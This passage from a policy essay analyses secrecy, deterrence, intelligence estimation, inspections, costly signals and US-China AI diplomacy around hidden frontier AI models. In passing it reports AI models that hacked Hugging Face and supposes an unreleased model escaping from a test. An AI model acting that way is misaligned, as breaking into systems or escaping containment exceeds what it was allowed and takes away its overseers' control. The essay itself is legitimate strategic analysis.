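Theft is probably the most attractive option for a country that is behind. Mueller thinks China's leaders might not want to interrupt American progress. They could let American companies do the expensive research, take the results through espionage, and try to put them to use faster than the United States. The public evidence since 2025 fits this strategy better than it fits plans for an attack. Chinese companies have distilled American models, and reports of Beijing's alarm over Mythos mentioned possible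 sanctions but did not mention an attack.

A successful theft could also calm a rival, because the rival would learn what the hidden model can do and might gain some of the same capability. Better security would prevent this. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. That seems an extreme response for a state with nuclear weapons. But a developer that hides its model and protects it well takes away a rival's less drastic options and leaves it guessing what the model can do.

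Accidents could look like sabotage too. If the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese developer's systems instead, officials in Beijing might well have assumed that the US government had ordered it.

Like nuclear sites, AI facilities could be attacked in a war that began for another reason. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent.

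### What has to be visible

Hiding a model does not affect all of MAIM's premises equally.

| Premise | What a rival has to see | Effect of hiding the model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival notices a bid for dominance | What the model can do and how it is changing | It may notice too late or raise a false alarm |
| The rival fears the bid | Very little | The fear remains and may grow |
| The rival can disrupt the project | Where the important people, computers or data are | A large strike is still possible, but precise sabotage is harder |
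| The developer holds back to avoid an attack | Whether the developer has crossed the red line | The developer may expect to get away with it |
| A developer that holds back is safe | Whether work has really stopped | Holding back may bring no protection |

The last of these premises gets little attention, but a threat works only if obeying it makes the target safer. If Anthropic stopped using Model 2 tomorrow, a foreign government would have no easy way to check. It might attack anyway, so Anthropic would have less reason to stop.

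Secrecy therefore weakens the assumptions that are supposed to make MAIM stable, while rival states remain afraid and keep much of their ability to attack. Data centres make this worse because outsiders can find them without knowing whether they are running a superintelligence or a customer service chatbot.

### Preparing to ride out the race

The United States could also prepare for a rival's AI without attacking it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that Washington focus on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. They were inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold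 War nuclear rivalry.

Each part of the strategy removes a reason to attack. In the threshold example, if the United States made its AI industry resilient enough to cut a rival's chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, the rival would gain from attacking only if it thought the probability of a hidden programme was above 67 per cent, rather than 25. If countermeasures cut the United States' loss from a rival's breakthrough from 100 to 50, its own threshold for attacking would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. If both countries took both measures, neither would gain from attacking the other, even if it was certain that the hidden programme existed.

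Protecting a country's own AI industry depends less on seeing the rival's best model than MAIM does. A backup data centre is useful against many kinds of attack, and better cyber defences help against criminals as well as foreign states. This strategy also avoids a problem with retaliation because, as Mueller notes, most measures to protect an AI industry give a country little extra power to attack anyone.

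Resilience has drawbacks, however. Companies would have to pay for security and spare capacity that might slow their research, and Mueller expects them to resist unless they are convinced of the need. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening a project against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. A country could reduce that danger by protecting its AI industry gradually and explaining what it was doing, but full protection would still remove the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

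Countermeasures also require a guess about what a rival's AI will be able to do, and a government that assumed the worst could spend without limit. But if it guessed too high, it would have wasted money on defences rather than attacked a rival that had no dangerous model.

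## What brings an inflated estimate down

Even a government that only builds defences has to guess how capable its rival's AI is, and a guess that is too high costs money or provokes the rival. The government can correct its guess by finding better evidence, analysing the evidence better, or agreeing with the rival to disclose more. Reassurance about the rival's intentions can make a high estimate less frightening, but it can't show what the rival's models can do.

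### Evidence of what a rival can't do

The Corona satellites could settle the missile gap debate because a launcher is large and stays in one place. Once photographs covered most of the likely sites, analysts could put an upper limit on the number of Soviet launchers.

An analyst can estimate the number of chips in a data centre from a photograph of its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If there are 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they could do about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days, which is the upper limit on the computing used to train any model there in that time. But this limit is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the chips may have spent those days answering customers' questions, and a developer with better methods gets a better model from the same amount of computing.

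Most other evidence sets a lower limit on a model's ability. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts showed that its unreleased model could do at least that much mathematics, but not where its ability stopped. A software flaw that a hidden model finds, or a leaked success on a hard test, also sets a lower limit. An analyst who collects only successes will often have reason to raise an estimate but almost never to lower it.

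To bring an estimate down, a service needs evidence of what the rival lacks. This can come from counts of chips and electricity supplies, or from the rival's behaviour. If a developer's staff still write code with the model it sells, the developer probably has nothing much better. A Chinese company still distilling American models probably has no stronger model of its own. An informant who reports that an expensive training run disappointed everyone is more useful here than one who reports rumours of a breakthrough.

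A service could also learn how long the rival's earlier models were used internally before release. If the last eight took two to five months, an analyst who suggests 18 months for the ninth should have a specific reason. This record would narrow the range of plausible estimates, which lowers a cautious planning figure even if the median stays the same. But the record would leave out models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never meant to release.

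### Dissent, probabilities and Team B

Analysts can sometimes correct an estimate with the evidence they already have. In a 1957 footnote, the US Army compared the forecast for Soviet bombers with the number leaving the factories, which gave readers something to check. A dissent about a hidden AI model would be most useful if it offered a similar check, such as evidence that the supposed model would need more chips than the rival owns. Officials also have to see the dissent. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq left out many dissents.

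Probabilities help because someone can score them later. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a company will disclose a much stronger internal model within six months. One says 90 per cent and the other 30, and the company discloses no such model. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.09, and the lower score is better. One forecast is little evidence of an analyst's accuracy, but dozens would show which analyst habitually exaggerates. Anthropic's regular risk reports would supply some of the outcomes, though they would not settle whether another company was still hiding something.

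Friedman found that officials tend to believe whichever statement they are reading. Agencies could also correct for this bias by having one group estimate the chance that a rival has a breakthrough and another the chance that it doesn't. If the first group says 60 per cent and the second says 50, the second answer implies a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and the agency could report the average, 55 per cent.

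Rival teams are a riskier remedy. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts review the secret evidence behind the agencies' annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. A presidential advisory board had pressed for this, partly because critics such as Wohlstetter had shown that earlier forecasts were too low. Two panels studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. A third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B. The organisers deliberately picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

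Team B argued that the CIA relied too heavily on measurable evidence and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The second criticism was reasonable, since that assumption had contributed to the underestimates of the 1960s. But Team B filled gaps in the evidence with its own view of Soviet aims. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had about 235. Team B also found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion and suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system.

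Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates had also exaggerated the pace of Soviet modernisation, every year from 1974, two years before Team B, until 1986. An outside team could have been valuable if it had looked for overestimates. Daniel Graham helped to produce Team B's inflated estimate as a member, but a year later he recognised inflation in another, criticising the beam-weapon theory for piling up worst-case assumptions.

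The choice of members largely decided the result. If an agency estimates a hidden lead of six months and invites only a team that says 12, a compromise will be about nine. If it also invites a team that says three, the average of all three is seven. Washington could easily repeat the mistake with AI by recruiting only people who expect superintelligence within two years. It would do better to have one team look for reasons the estimate is too high and another for reasons it is too low, and to make both state probabilities that someone can check.

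### Inspections that expose secrets

Rivals could also reduce uncertainty by agreeing to inspections, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. Inspections thorough enough to show that each side is complying may also teach inspectors things that help their own government attack or copy what they saw. If verifying compliance takes more inspection than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off without an arms race.

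An invented example shows how an agreement can fail. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, the state no longer gains from cheating on average. But if inspections this thorough would expose secrets worth 15, and avoiding an arms race would save the state only 10, it would refuse the agreement. It would accept if better inspection methods exposed secrets worth only 6.

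Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after 1991 as one of their cases. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors looking for weapons would also learn how to find him. American intelligence did use the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and American and British aircraft attacked some of those services in December 1998. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, which looked like proof that he had weapons to hide. Inspections that should have lowered the estimate helped keep it high, because a state may keep inspectors out to protect something other than what they are looking for.

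AI companies would face a similar choice over letting foreign evaluators test their internal models.

| What outsiders receive | What they could learn | What the developer would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores that the developer publishes | Roughly what it says the model can do | Very little |
| A chance to put their own questions to the model | What this model can do on those questions | Answers that could help to train a rival model |
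| The model's weights and training records | Whether the developer has held back a stronger version of it | The model and the methods behind it |
| Records of computing in every large data centre | Whether there could be another, undisclosed model | The locations, capacity and use of those data centres |

The evaluators also have secrets to protect. A private test stops being private once the developer has seen the questions. A test of cyberattacks might also show the developer which attacks the evaluators' government knows about.

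The measure in the last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Patell and Guest point out that a foreign government would have to confirm both that the models it knows about are not dangerous and that there are no powerful models it doesn't know about. Evaluators could test Mythos 5 for a month without learning anything about Model 2. Patell and Guest think the second task might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

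Such thorough inspection might not make an attack less likely. In the earlier threshold example, suppose inspection lowered the estimated chance that a programme existed from 40 to 15 per cent, but also showed where the important work happened, raising the chance that an attack would stop the programme from 30 to 80 per cent. The expected benefit of attacking would stay at 12.

Developers could ease the trade-off by having a trusted third party run the tests and pass on only the scores. Germany relied on its allies in a similar way to learn about Mythos, but Beijing has no such allies. A developer could also deposit dated test results with a neutral body and let rivals read them a year later, when they would reveal less of commercial or military value. The results would come too late to settle a current dispute, but would show whether past estimates had been too high.

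### Showing restraint

A government might worry less about a rival's hidden lead if it trusted the rival not to abuse that lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A private promise requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would make one as readily as a peaceful government would. They therefore examine four kinds of costly signal.

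| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may care little about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base to protect an ally | An aggressive state would pay too |
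| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its promise | Placing assets in escrow | The deposit might have to be enormous |

Sunk costs are weak evidence of restraint. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to a restrained America and 500 to an aggressive one, which would use the peace to get ahead and then dominate everyone else. The aggressive America would match any payment that the restrained one would be willing to make. A deposit works differently because America would lose it by breaking its promise. In this example, the deposit would have to exceed 400, the extra gain from domination.

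Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a signal has to remain convincing after AI has made the United States far stronger, when today's penalties may look trivial. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. A sincere president leaves office, and officials who never wanted domination may start to want it once it is within reach. A large deposit would still give later officials a reason for restraint, unlike an expensive gesture by an earlier president.

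The most ambitious reassurance would be to make it impossible for the United States to use AI this way, for instance by building models that refuse to help. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a foreign government would struggle to verify that they do. The refusal would also have to carry over when one model helped build the next, and to cover ordinary research that could lead to new weapons. Patell and Guest suggest more modest near-term steps, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave.

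They are more optimistic about adversaries who are uncertain, because a signal doesn't have to be completely convincing. Suppose a rival thinks each of the three conditions for such a threat, discussed earlier, is 80 per cent likely. The combined probability is 51 per cent, well above the 25 per cent threshold for an attack. If American signals cut the probability of the last condition, that America would abuse its advantage, to 35 per cent, the combined probability falls to 22 per cent, even though the rival's estimate of American AI has not changed. Reassurance could lower that estimate too, because analysts with little evidence tend to infer a rival's capabilities from its supposed aims, as Team B did.

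### The US-China channel and dialogue

Patell and Guest expect diplomacy to provide only weak evidence of intentions. But regular meetings can provide new evidence as governments change, and can lead to stronger commitments. The United States and China have resumed these meetings after a break of more than two years.

The delegations were poorly matched at the previous official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

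Chinese and US teams held their first session on AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither statement mentions unreleased models, inspections or limits on research.

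The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. If the American official doesn't know what a private company's internal models are doing, a quick answer may be wrong.

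Chinese commentators wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the governments agree on what makes a risk serious, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would make the two countries' test results easier to compare, but they would not oblige anyone to test a model that stays internal, since the practices apply before a release.

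Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By Patell and Guest's standards, the agreement is close to cheap talk. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections.

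The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Disclosure requirements for unreleased systems would matter more for estimates of a hidden lead.

### If the hidden lead is real

A channel that worked well could reveal a hidden lead. If Washington reported that an unreleased model had escaped from a test, Beijing would learn that the model existed and something about what it could do. Disclosure lowers an estimate only if it was too high. If the rival is right to be afraid, disclosure will confirm its fear, and in some models of AI races, states take more risks when they discover they are close together.

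Whether this makes secrecy safer depends on how likely the rival already thinks a dangerous programme is. Suppose a government attacks if it puts that chance above 25 per cent. If its estimate starts at 20 per cent, it does not attack under secrecy, but full disclosure would lead it to attack in the one case in five when the programme is real. If its estimate starts at 40 per cent, it always attacks under secrecy, and disclosure would prevent the attack whenever there was no programme. So disclosure helps most when the rival's estimate is badly inflated, and is most dangerous when a programme exists but the rival thinks it unlikely.

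Disclosure also does less harm if the rival is already preparing for the worst. Suppose a planner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a hidden lead is three months and a 20 per cent chance that it is 12, and prepares for 12. If disclosure shows that the lead is three months, the planner can relax. If it shows that the lead is 12, preparations are already under way, although the planner's government may become more willing to sabotage the leader's project.

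Gilpatric's speech of October 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis, only partly supports the objection. It exposed Khrushchev's bluff, but he already knew how few long-range missiles he had. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview revealed to China a real American lead in finding software flaws, and the public record shows no attack in response. One case can't show how Beijing would react to a much larger lead.

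If a developer publishes only when it has little to hide, rivals will learn to read its silence as a sign of a large lead. Reporting on a fixed schedule, whatever the news, avoids this. Permanent secrecy may not be possible, as the leaks to Mills suggest, and a government that learns of a lead from a leak may wonder why the other side hid it.

When the lead is real, disclosure is safer if it comes with a measure that reduces the danger to the rival. If Anthropic gave Chinese companies the same early warning of software flaws that members of Project Glasswing get, they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them, and Beijing would have less to fear from the model that found them. But this would also strengthen a rival's defences, which Washington might not allow.
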